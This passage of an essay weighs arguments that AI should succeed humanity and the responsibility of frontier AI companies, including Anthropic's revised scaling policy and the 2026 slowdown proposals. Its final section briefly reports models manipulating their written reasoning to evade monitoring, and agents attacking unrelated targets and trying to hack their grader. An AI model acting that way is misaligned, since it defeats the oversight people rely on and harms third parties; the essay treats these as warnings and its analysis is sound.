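4. If people can greatly improve life for future generations at a comparatively small cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who those generations are.

Shiller concludes that the good and decent thing would be for humanity to let itself die out and leave its resources to its artificial children. He supports the fourth premise with the example of climate change. Most people think it wrong to ruin the climate for our own gain, even though the people who suffer would never have been born if we had acted differently. He sees no clear line between making the future worse and failing to make it better.

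Shiller rules out force and suicide. Humanity would shrink over the generations while living alongside its artificial offspring, and anyone who wanted natural children could have them. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and eight billion people would become fewer than a million after 13 generations, or about 400 years. That assumes everyone takes part. If a small community kept having larger families, its descendants would eventually be most of the human race, so a voluntary extinction would probably never be complete. Shiller's argument supports, at most, a slow handover in which some people stay, not one that a few companies complete within years.

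The third premise has an implication that most people won't want to accept. In a footnote, Shiller finds it about as plausible that people should eradicate all animal life on Earth to make room for artificial creatures. This is consistent, but a reader who would rather keep the animals has a reason to doubt that we should always replace a good life with a better one. Shiller answers the objection that human variety is worth preserving by saying that artificial minds could be even more varied, and that small human communities would be enough to preserve it.

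One reader of *Alignment and succession* imagined a forest whose wolves and bears never attacked people. The reader would gladly replace many existing forests with forests like it, but not all of them, because variety has value. Applied to minds, this reasoning supports creating new kinds alongside humanity, but not ending humanity.

### Would anyone be there?

If the successors feel nothing, the second premise fails. They might build cities and prove theorems for millions of years without anyone enjoying or understanding any of it. Several people sympathetic to succession accept this. The astronomer Martin Rees told Faggella that humanity is a stepping stone to a new form of intelligence, but the episode is titled *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*.

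*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues that only a living body with a metabolism can meet the condition, so an AI would be a philosophical zombie, which acts conscious but has no experiences. The argument depends on idealism, the doctrine that reality is fundamentally mental, which few people who doubt machine consciousness would accept. Shiller replies to such doubts that if artificial parts can do what neurons do, the whole should behave as we do. Shiller adds that we already credit other animals with experiences because they resemble us in behaviour and in how their minds work.

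That is a good reason to take machine consciousness seriously, but it does little to help us recognise it. A language model trained on human writing will describe feelings fluently whether or not it has any. Shiller concedes that it is very reasonable to think we might never know.

Ordinary expected-value calculations are a poor guide under this uncertainty. Suppose the successors' lives would be ten times as good as ours if they were conscious and worth nothing if they weren't. Replacing people with the same number of successors would then raise the expected total whenever the chance of consciousness was above 10%. By that calculation, it could be right to accept a nearly 90% chance of a world with nobody in it. We would lose much less by waiting, because people can build the machines later, whereas the machines might have no reason to bring people back.

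Consciousness isn't sufficient either, since a conscious successor could be miserable.

### Would its aims be worth anything?

A system can be very good at pursuing a goal that isn't worthwhile. If a conscious superintelligence wanted only to calculate more digits of pi, it would turn as much of the universe as possible into calculators. Moravec's comparison of AI to children obscures this possibility. Human children share their parents' basic emotions, so parents can usually see some point in what their children go on to do.

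Patel objected that even if we count the machines as our offspring, kinship alone is no comfort, since the Nazis were human too. Sutton answered that humanity's record is poor and that he is open to change. Patel replied that Russians in the early 1900s also had good reasons to want change, and got the Bolshevik Revolution. When he suggested giving AI good values, as parents try to do with children, Sutton asked whether everyone agrees on any values. There may be none, but parents raise honest children without first settling moral philosophy, and Sutton didn't explain why AI developers couldn't try to do the same.

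Faggella can answer better, because he requires a successor to be worthy, and one with worthless aims wouldn't be. To meet that condition, developers would have to know which aims are good and how to give them to a machine, and current training methods don't instill chosen aims reliably. Anyone who takes the condition seriously should therefore oppose building a successor with today's methods.

Forethought considers handing major decisions to AI systems that revise their values through careful philosophy, because keeping something close to present human values might lose almost all the value the future could hold. The idea isn't foolish, since people were once confident that slavery was acceptable. But Forethought itself raises a serious practical difficulty, which is that the moral truths these systems discovered might seem alien to us. People would then struggle to tell a wise system from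 one whose training had gone wrong.

### Inevitable and voluntary

Sutton's case for succession is mainly that it can't be avoided. He argues that no government or shared opinion controls the world, that researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Patel accepted all four steps. The last is the weakest, since the most powerful people are rarely the most intelligent, though it becomes more plausible as the gap in intelligence grows.

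The first step depends partly on policy. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) recommended avoiding "centralized control based on fear/safety", so he argues against the kind of coordination that could prevent his forecast from coming true. He also wanted people to greet the next step in the universe's development with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

Nothing in the four steps justifies the pride. Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), objects that many who welcome AI successors confuse evolution with progress. Natural selection favours whatever spreads, including parasites. Sutton told Patel that the outcome could be good or bad, but he called it an "unalloyed good" at the National University of Singapore, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*.

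He also said it was very important that change be voluntary and not imposed on people. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his view, because if succession is inevitable, nobody can refuse it. A retirement is comfortable partly because the person agreed to it and has a pension that no one else can cancel.

People now alive have homes, plans and children, and they have claims on one another that a better future world wouldn't cancel. A landlord may not evict a family because happier tenants would like the flat, and the machines that would replace us don't exist yet. Shiller respects these claims by requiring that we sacrifice little. Bostrom's argument from cures doesn't support the successor view, because it is based only on the interests of people already alive.

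Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) argue in *Human Extinction and AI* that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value, so AI successors would be justified only if something like a virus or a ruined climate was about to destroy us anyway. Their view keeps much of what attracted Moravec, since the machines would still carry on human thought, but humans would not have to make way for them.

### Page, Musk and speciesism

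Philosophers use "speciesism" for prejudice in favour of one's own species, by analogy with racism. The term reached the AI industry through an argument between Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk. According to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, which draws on Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, the two argued at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Musk warned that machines might replace people, and Page asked why that would matter and accused him of favouring his own species. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes a report that dates the argument to 2015. Musk told the story again in April 2026, at the time of his court case against OpenAI, according to Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026). Much of the story comes from Musk's side, so it is better evidence of what he objected to than of exactly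 what Page believed.

Page's charge has some merit. If a machine could suffer, it would be wrong to ignore its pain just because it was made of silicon. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton has argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. He is right if those systems have interests of their own. But people who oppose speciesism usually want to protect weaker creatures from cleverer ones. They don't think greater intelligence gives people the right to kill chickens, and by the same principle it wouldn't give a superintelligence the right to take our place.

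*Why I am not a successionist* gives a different defence, based on preferring humanity the way people prefer their own families, without claiming that humans are objectively worth more. Shiller warns that attachments like this also lie behind racial and sexual prejudice. The warning applies when a preference leads someone to harm or neglect others who exist. Declining to create a rival doesn't do this, because a machine that nobody builds can't be wronged.

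Musk's position has become less clear. He has long warned that humanity might be only a "biological bootloader" for AI. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", as quoted in Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026). Many readers took this as support for replacing people, though he didn't mention what would happen to them. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that he still has concerns about safety.

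### Agreeing on the forecast

Sutton and Yudkowsky both expect that researchers will build superintelligence if nobody stops them, and that it will end up in power. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, finds that disputes over whether AI will protect or succeed humanity involve both opposing forecasts and opposing evaluations. Sutton and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether the outcome they expect would be good. Another demonstration that AI can outwit people would therefore encourage Sutton and alarm Yudkowsky, without requiring either to change his forecast.

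Yudkowsky and Sutton disagree about some of the facts. Yudkowsky expects people to die, while Sutton expects them to retire, and they would probably differ on whether the machines' aims will be worth having. Research into machine consciousness and values could therefore bring their views closer, but more evidence of what the machines can do won't.

The successor view is also convenient for the people who build AI. Jan Kulveit argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that people who work on a technology they think may end humanity feel a painful conflict, and that a story in which they are the heroes relieves it. The story may still be true, but its convenience is a reason for builders to check it more strictly than a less flattering one.

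A milder view, known as "handover", has more support. Its supporters want a benevolent AI to have the final say over humanity's future, but they expect humans to live on under it. Connor Williams (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that Ruxandra Teslo estimated that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. Her figure is a rough impression, and she had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier. Amodei rejected the idea in late November, though Williams thinks Amodei's writing still implies it.

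*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes a man who builds AI at one of the big laboratories and expects an AI to rule humanity permanently. He called this "not my preferred outcome", but said that he could see no alternative and that it was much better than everyone dying.

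## Companies that warn of the danger and build anyway: who is responsible

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research on training AI models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Huamani, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). However, Hubinger worries about later, self-improving models rather than today's (The Rundown AI, *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*).

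According to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Amodei also called for the industry to slow down, but he planned to keep building. Coxon and his former colleagues therefore share much of the same forecast but disagree about whether it is acceptable for someone who believes it to help build the technology.

### Why developers carry most of the responsibility

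The leaders of a frontier AI company foresee the danger of superintelligence, can act on it, profit from the work and hold evidence that others lack. Few other people are in all four positions. Campaigners foresee the danger but cannot switch off a model. Shareholders profit from AI but know little about how the models behave, and officials have power but lack evidence.

Writing in a personal capacity about the danger of AI, Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, said that at the company "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan reports. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks in July, which shows that a company can stop. A great deal of money is at stake. Anthropic's share sale in November raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Anthropic also decided which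 of METR's evidence the public could read.

The developers' decisions may also be the last that people make alone. When a car maker makes a mistake, later engineers can correct it. If AI systems take over the engineering, people may be unable to correct a mistake in the goals and limits they gave those systems.

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought responsibility grows with power. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that older moral theories dealt mostly with how people treat their neighbours, whereas modern technology can determine whether there will be any people at all. Those who hold such power have to answer for it, as parents answer for a child who can't protect itself. When humanity's survival is at stake, Jonas wanted people to give bad forecasts more weight than good ones. He allowed a leader to risk everything to avert a catastrophe, as in war, but not to reach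 a better future. That would rule out risking humanity's survival for a century of medical progress. It doesn't clearly rule out what Anthropic is doing, because Anthropic says it is trying to prevent something worse.

Blay Whitby, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, has long urged AI researchers to accept professional duties. In *How to Avoid a Robot Takeover* (2000), he and Kane Oliver concluded that machines could come to dominate people, but that this was neither inevitable nor probable. If they are right, the outcome depends on how people design and introduce the machines, so the designers can't disclaim responsibility by calling it inevitable.

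Other professions have rules for such cases. An engineer who thinks a bridge has a one-in-ten chance of collapsing may not approve it, even if the client would find someone else to sign. The next engineer would probably refuse too, partly for fear of losing a licence. AI researchers need no licence, so a company can much more easily replace one who refuses.

Developers also impose the risk on people who have not agreed to it. Everyone does this to some extent, for example by driving. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly passes this test, since most people benefit from road transport, the law limits how dangerously anyone may drive, and insurers compensate the injured. A 10% risk of extinction is much harder to justify, because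 no one can opt out of it and no one would be left to compensate. Someone who expects great benefits from AI could argue that taking the risk is to most people's advantage, but Hansson's test also requires the system to be fair, and Anthropic's shareholders stand to gain far more than most of the people who share the risk.

### Anthropic's reason for building

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and have since presented their company as the more responsible one. According to Coxon, they reason that no rival will act as responsibly, so Anthropic has the best chance of working out how to build superintelligence safely. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

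Anthropic can point to some good it has done by building AI while warning of its dangers. Anthropic (2026) says in its announcement of the new version of the policy that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version in 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have followed, and add that these policies helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. A company that sells AI can also go beyond proposing a safeguard, as campaigners do, and show that it works without being too great a burden. Anthropic did this in 2025 with filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons.

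But Anthropic also puts pressure on the companies it is racing against. Its models are among the strongest on sale, so OpenAI and Google now have to race against it too.

### The promise to pause

Until 24 February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The version that took effect that day dropped that commitment. Anthropic now lists safeguards it will maintain whatever other companies do, and stricter ones it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to adopt alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told Time magazine that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

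Some conditional promises to delay still apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined in February as ones that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
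| Every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can show that it contains the risk | To match or exceed their overall safety, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are close behind or ahead, and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |

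The last row is an inference from the other three, and it describes the case Anthropic gave as its reason for the change. In February the company wrote that this case had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The promises therefore cover the cases in which Anthropic loses least by delaying.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He expected that meeting the old requirements for much stronger models could have meant pausing for years, and he doesn't think it is good for responsible companies to slow down when others won't. A pause might not have alarmed governments either. Anthropic can no longer show that the risk of its models helping to make biological weapons is low, but it lacks compelling evidence that the risk is high. Karnofsky fears that a company that stopped in this "grey zone" would seem to be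 raising a false alarm. He accepts that pausing alone might one day be the best option, but he didn't want the company bound to it in advance.

He also reports that the old rules put distorting pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments. Williams and Freund explain that if admitting a model is dangerous triggers very expensive measures, the company has a reason not to admit it. This is a fair criticism of the old policy, and also a reason for someone outside the company to make the assessment.

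Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its word. The old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky accepts that people easily got the impression that the promise was binding, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. The company may have gained trust, staff and influence from a commitment it never fully made.

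Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's change to its commitments at first, but came to think that being honest about a promise is better than making one the company won't keep. That seems right, but the change has a drawback. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals didn't match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

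Anthropic's policy attributes the change to "a collective action problem", in which each company does what is best for itself and all end up worse off, but Karnofsky writes that he doesn't think of the race as a coordination problem. If Anthropic is right, its main duty is to seek rules that bind everyone, and Williams and Freund thought its efforts to do so fell short of what its own reasoning required.

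### "Someone else will build it"

According to the replaceability argument, doing something harmful is excusable if someone else would otherwise do it. Anthropic's procedures include a version of this argument. When the company justifies going ahead partly by comparing its own risk with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", it must explain the comparison in a report. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve. These checks are useful, but critics dispute Anthropic's assumption that the other risks are unavoidable.

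Jonathan Glover examined the argument in 1975 in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if nobody did the research, but correctly points out that another applicant would take the job. Glover noted that the same argument would excuse hired killers and torturers, since someone else can always be found to do the work. Yet he thought that anyone who judges actions by their consequences would find it hard to refute.

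Glover distinguished it from the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, 100 armed bandits each steal a different villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager notices losing a single bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm.

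A student quoted in Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a summary of a class on Glover, objected that a person's share of a harm such as city smog is very small. A researcher's share of the risk of extinction would not be small. If 1,000 researchers together raise the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point, the expected deaths are one per cent of eight billion people, or 80 million, and each researcher's share is 80,000.

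That calculation doesn't work against a researcher whose replacement would do exactly the same work. Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help much either, because the researcher can describe the act as taking a job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take. If everyone did only that, nothing would change.

Glover looked instead at the side effects of accepting or refusing the job. A scientist who refuses can do something more useful, whereas the other applicants may not care whether their work is useful. A refusal on principle may also influence colleagues, and the scientist can then criticise the research without seeming a hypocrite. A scientist who accepts makes the job more respectable, and years of acting against their beliefs may corrupt them. Glover admitted, however, that a scientist with no influence, no other prospects and a large family to feed might do less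 harm by accepting.

Glover was less impressed by people who refuse to take part only to keep themselves blameless, because others may suffer as a result. This favours Anthropic's view that a careful company shouldn't withdraw merely to avoid taking part. But Glover also described what he called spirals, in which each person's choice, whether to refuse or to break a commitment, can make others more likely to do the same.

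### When a careful company reduces the risk

Anthropic makes a stronger claim than Glover's scientist. It says that it will do the work better than whoever would replace it.

Suppose a careless company is certain to build the first superintelligence, with a 20% risk of catastrophe. A careful company would run a risk of only 10%. If the careful company enters the race and has an even chance of leading it, the average risk falls to 15%:

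0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%

But a new competitor may make everyone hurry. If the added racing increases the risk by less than five percentage points, entry helps. If it adds more, the careful company has made things worse, even though it is more careful than its rival. The answer changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Average risk before counting the added racing | Points that racing can add before entry does harm |
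|---|---|---|
| The careful company has an even chance of leading | 15% | 5 |
| It has only a one-in-four chance of leading | 17.5% | 2.5 |
| It has an even chance, but competition makes it less careful, so its own risk is 16% | 18% | 2 |
| It has an even chance, and the careless company copies some of its safeguards, so that company's risk falls to 16% | 13% | 7 |

Nobody has measured any of these quantities. The third case shows why the dropped promise matters to Anthropic's own argument. A careful company's entry helps only if it stays careful when its rivals are close, and Anthropic no longer promises to delay in that situation. Other companies have copied its safety policy, which counts in its favour, as in the last case.

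The calculation also assumes that the only alternative to entering was doing nothing. The founders could have studied safety without building leading models, or campaigned for regulation. If either of these would have reduced the risk from 20% to 14%, it would have been better than entering, even if racing added no risk.

Leaving the race now is a different decision from staying out of it at the start. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its rivals would keep what they have learned and would probably hire many of its staff. Leaving might therefore be wrong even if entering was wrong too. Anyone who helped start a race they can't safely leave has a special duty to help end it.

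Even if entry reduces the risk to 15%, the company still imposes a large risk on people who never agreed to it. The replaceability argument can excuse this only while others would build the AI anyway. A company that relies on the argument should therefore support binding rules that would stop both itself and its rivals.

### The statement of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, *The MisAnthropic Statement* called the company "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, accused Anthropic of presenting recursive self-improvement to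 investors as a core advantage, weakening its promise to pause, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

A company that warns of a danger while selling the technology is not necessarily dishonest if it believes that staying ahead reduces the danger. The charge about the promise is true, though the promise always had a way out.

The charge about lobbying could damage Anthropic's defence the most, because a company can't cite the lack of rules as its reason for building while working to prevent them. Whether the charge holds depends largely on what the company asked for. In 2024, Anthropic proposed changes that narrowed a California safety bill, SB 1047, and then told the governor that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic can argue that its changes made the bill workable, though a critic can argue that they weakened it.

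More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including winners of the Nobel Prize, the Turing Award and the Fields Medal. Their views on AI vary widely. Nate Soares wants to ban superintelligence, while Guillaume Verdon founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The two can hardly agree that Anthropic is moving too quickly, so their signatures are better evidence about its branding and power than about the pace of its work. Some signatories also have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin, for instance, co-founded Elon Musk's xAI and now runs another AI company.

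The organisers could have been more open about their own role. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety wrote that it had "joined" a coalition. Six days later, it wrote in its newsletter that it had led the statement.

Glover's point about influence helps to explain why a reputation for safety matters morally. A worried researcher may refuse a job at a company known for recklessness, but a job at a company known for caution is easier to accept, and friends are less likely to object. If Anthropic is as careful as people think, its reputation attracts conscientious people to jobs where they can do some good, but if it isn't, the reputation helps to recruit people for work they would otherwise have refused.

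Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has a different complaint, that Anthropic has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current systems (AI Now Institute, *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*). A company's duty to prevent the harm its products do today doesn't depend on any forecast about superintelligence, and its rivals' behaviour is a poor excuse for neglecting that duty.

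### What Joseph Rotblat achieved by leaving

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build an atomic bomb, in 1944. He had convinced himself that the Allies could stop Germany from using such a bomb only by having one too and threatening to retaliate. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes him as writing that he never intended the Allies to use it, even against Germany. His reasoning resembles the argument for a careful AI company, since he too was helping to build something terrible because he feared who else might have it.

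Towards the end of 1944, Joseph Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project long before. He resigned and returned to England, as he recalls in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear Germany would not succeed.

Rotblat's departure did not stop the bomb, which the United States used on two Japanese cities in August 1945. It also did not lead to a series of refusals by other scientists. The authorities accused him of spying and forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, according to the Pugwash history blog's *Rotblat* (2009). His reasons therefore could not influence them.

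Rotblat achieved more over a longer period. He spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons, and in 1995 he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash, the organisation of scientists he had helped found. He might have done this even if he had stayed on the Manhattan Project, since other veterans of the project also campaigned, but leaving gave him an authority they lacked.

Coxon was free to explain himself. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders cited the builders' own fears when he announced plans for a bill to pause AI development. Anthropic's policy promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. This promise has a downside for the company, and it preserves one of the main benefits of leaving. But Anthropic kept building and sold its shares ten weeks later.

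Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb, and he left when it became clear that Germany was not building one. A researcher who works on dangerous AI because rivals are careless could likewise decide in advance what would end that justification, such as an agreement among the leading companies or a broken promise by their own. Without such a condition, the researcher can easily keep relying on a temporary excuse for a whole career.

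### Sharing the responsibility

Thousands of people contribute to each new model. When a large organisation does harm, each person can point to someone else who decided, approved or paid. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands.

Christopher Kutz, a legal philosopher who signed the November statement, argued in his influential *Complicity* (2000) that people who intentionally take part in a collective wrong are accountable for what the group does, whether or not their own part made a difference. This is a firmer reply to the replaceability argument than Glover's, but it may assign too much responsibility to some participants. A researcher who joins Anthropic only to find faults in its models also helps build those models, and few people would blame that researcher as much as the executive who sets the release date. People's responsibility should depend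 partly on what they do in the group and what they could change.

Executives have the heaviest duties because they decide what the company builds and when. At a minimum, they should state the conditions under which they would stop, let an independent body see the evidence, and support rules that would bind their own company. Commercial pressure makes this hard, but it is a weak excuse for people who chose to found a company, raise money and set its targets.

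Individual researchers have less power, but a few are very difficult to replace. Someone who knows how to train a leading model can slow the work by leaving, at least for a while. A safety researcher who is easy to replace may have a reason to stay, because the successor might care less about safety. Researchers can also act together. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July 2026 that called for tools to deliberately slow the automation of AI research. Coxon asked researchers whether they should put their heads down "because ‘it’s happening anyway’" or demand different conditions. If enough of them demand different conditions, the work may not go ahead without those conditions.

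Investors help create the pressure that executives complain about. They can't easily claim ignorance, since Anthropic told them in its filing that it might soon reach its own threshold for dramatically accelerated research. A small shareholder has almost no influence, but a fund considering buying billions of dollars of shares can ask what the company would do if safety required it to stop selling its best product, and can refuse to invest.

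Governments can remove the replaceability excuse, at least within their borders, by making every company follow the same rules. Until they do, companies are in a harder position, but an unacceptable risk is still unacceptable. Governments also have rivals. Huamani reports that the Trump administration has been keen to win the race against Chinese AI companies. A state that refuses to restrain its developers because another country would overtake them is also using the replaceability argument, and should likewise be willing to accept limits that bind both sides.

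## The September 2026 call to slow down and who has the right to decide

Within one week in September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive each wrote that AI development should slow down, but both companies kept building. If a slowdown comes, someone will have to decide what pace is too fast, and that decision will affect billions of people who work for neither company.

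### Pachocki's warning

Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, recalls a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him that he would live to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves". Based on results inside OpenAI, he now expects that progress could continue at its present speed until AI systems increasingly drive their own development.

Pachocki's most specific worry is that OpenAI can rely less and less on its models' written reasoning to monitor them. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now manipulate that reasoning. Pachocki expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how confident developers are in their monitoring.

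Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes Pachocki's central judgement that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the companies share safety standards. He also wants the companies' own safety policies to become mandatory, with auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them.

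Yet he thinks there is one strong argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, which is that people need them to defend against other AI systems. Kahn finds this circular. The Chinese WeChat commentary account 底线思维 (2026) is harsher. In *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* ("We must not let Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes scare us"), it argues that someone who says both that he must be fastest and that everyone should slow down can only act on the first. A company acting alone can't do both, but the two are compatible if everyone slows together, because defenders don't need to hurry when attackers aren't hurrying.

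OpenAI has promised to act alone if necessary. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that the company will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". OpenAI itself would decide when this was needed.

OpenAI's research priorities show how much a company already decides for everyone else. OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematics by concentrating on it, but it gives priority to self-improvement and automated alignment research, which it considers more urgent. Mowshowitz would rather have AI that was worse at improving itself and better at medical research. Many people would probably agree with him, but OpenAI didn't have to consult them before setting its priorities.

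### What Amodei asked for

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face, in which a group of OpenAI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

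He proposed a three-step plan. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of continuing access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic immediately committed to this and promised the evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026).

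In the next step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. In the last step, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote in an earlier essay that he didn't see how anyone could persuade authoritarian countries to stop. He now asks governments to try "to the extent this is possible", a small change but an important one for the plan.

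Amodei is asking companies to slow down rather than pause. They would keep training and improving models, but they would take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He expects progress to "still seem fast". When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models offer plenty to study, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work would greatly reduce the risk.

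This is close to Bostrom's advice to delay late rather than early. But models become worth studying at about the same time as they become dangerous, so a society that waits for the ideal moment may have little time left to organise anything. Pacing is also harder to define than a pause, which can be a simple rule that nobody may train a model above a certain size before a certain date. "Adequate time" means whatever the person in charge thinks is adequate, so under Amodei's plan it matters even more who that person is.

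### What the companies have done since

Altman quickly promised to let in evaluators too, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement among the major laboratories but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. One was President Trump, who blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

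The idea had come from the companies' own staff, in the July letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. The signatories included Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. In a comment on the letter, Stephanie Chan listed Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the leaders who had publicly supported being able to slow down. Amodei went further than the letter, which asked only for that ability, and said it was time to slow down.

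So far the companies have done more to give evaluators access than to slow down. METR estimated that in October, a month after the essay, Anthropic's models were still improving at about twice their earlier rate. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra. It may be too early to expect more, since Amodei thinks the larger steps require other companies and governments to act, but Anthropic could have taken longer over its own models without anyone's permission.

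Kaplan has since worked on how to measure the speed of AI progress, which any speed limit would require. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published on 4 December 2026, he wrote that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in models' capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. California's SB 53, an AI safety law of 2025, uses that number to define a frontier model, so its definition would apparently exclude most of the 2026 Claude models.

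A fixed limit on computing power also gets weaker every year. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. After one year at that rate, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would allow models that used to need 6 × 10²⁶, and after two years, models that used to need 3.6 × 10²⁷. To hold capability constant, a government would have to divide the limit by six each year. After three years the limit would be below 5 × 10²³, and the rule would cover training runs that many universities and ordinary businesses could afford.

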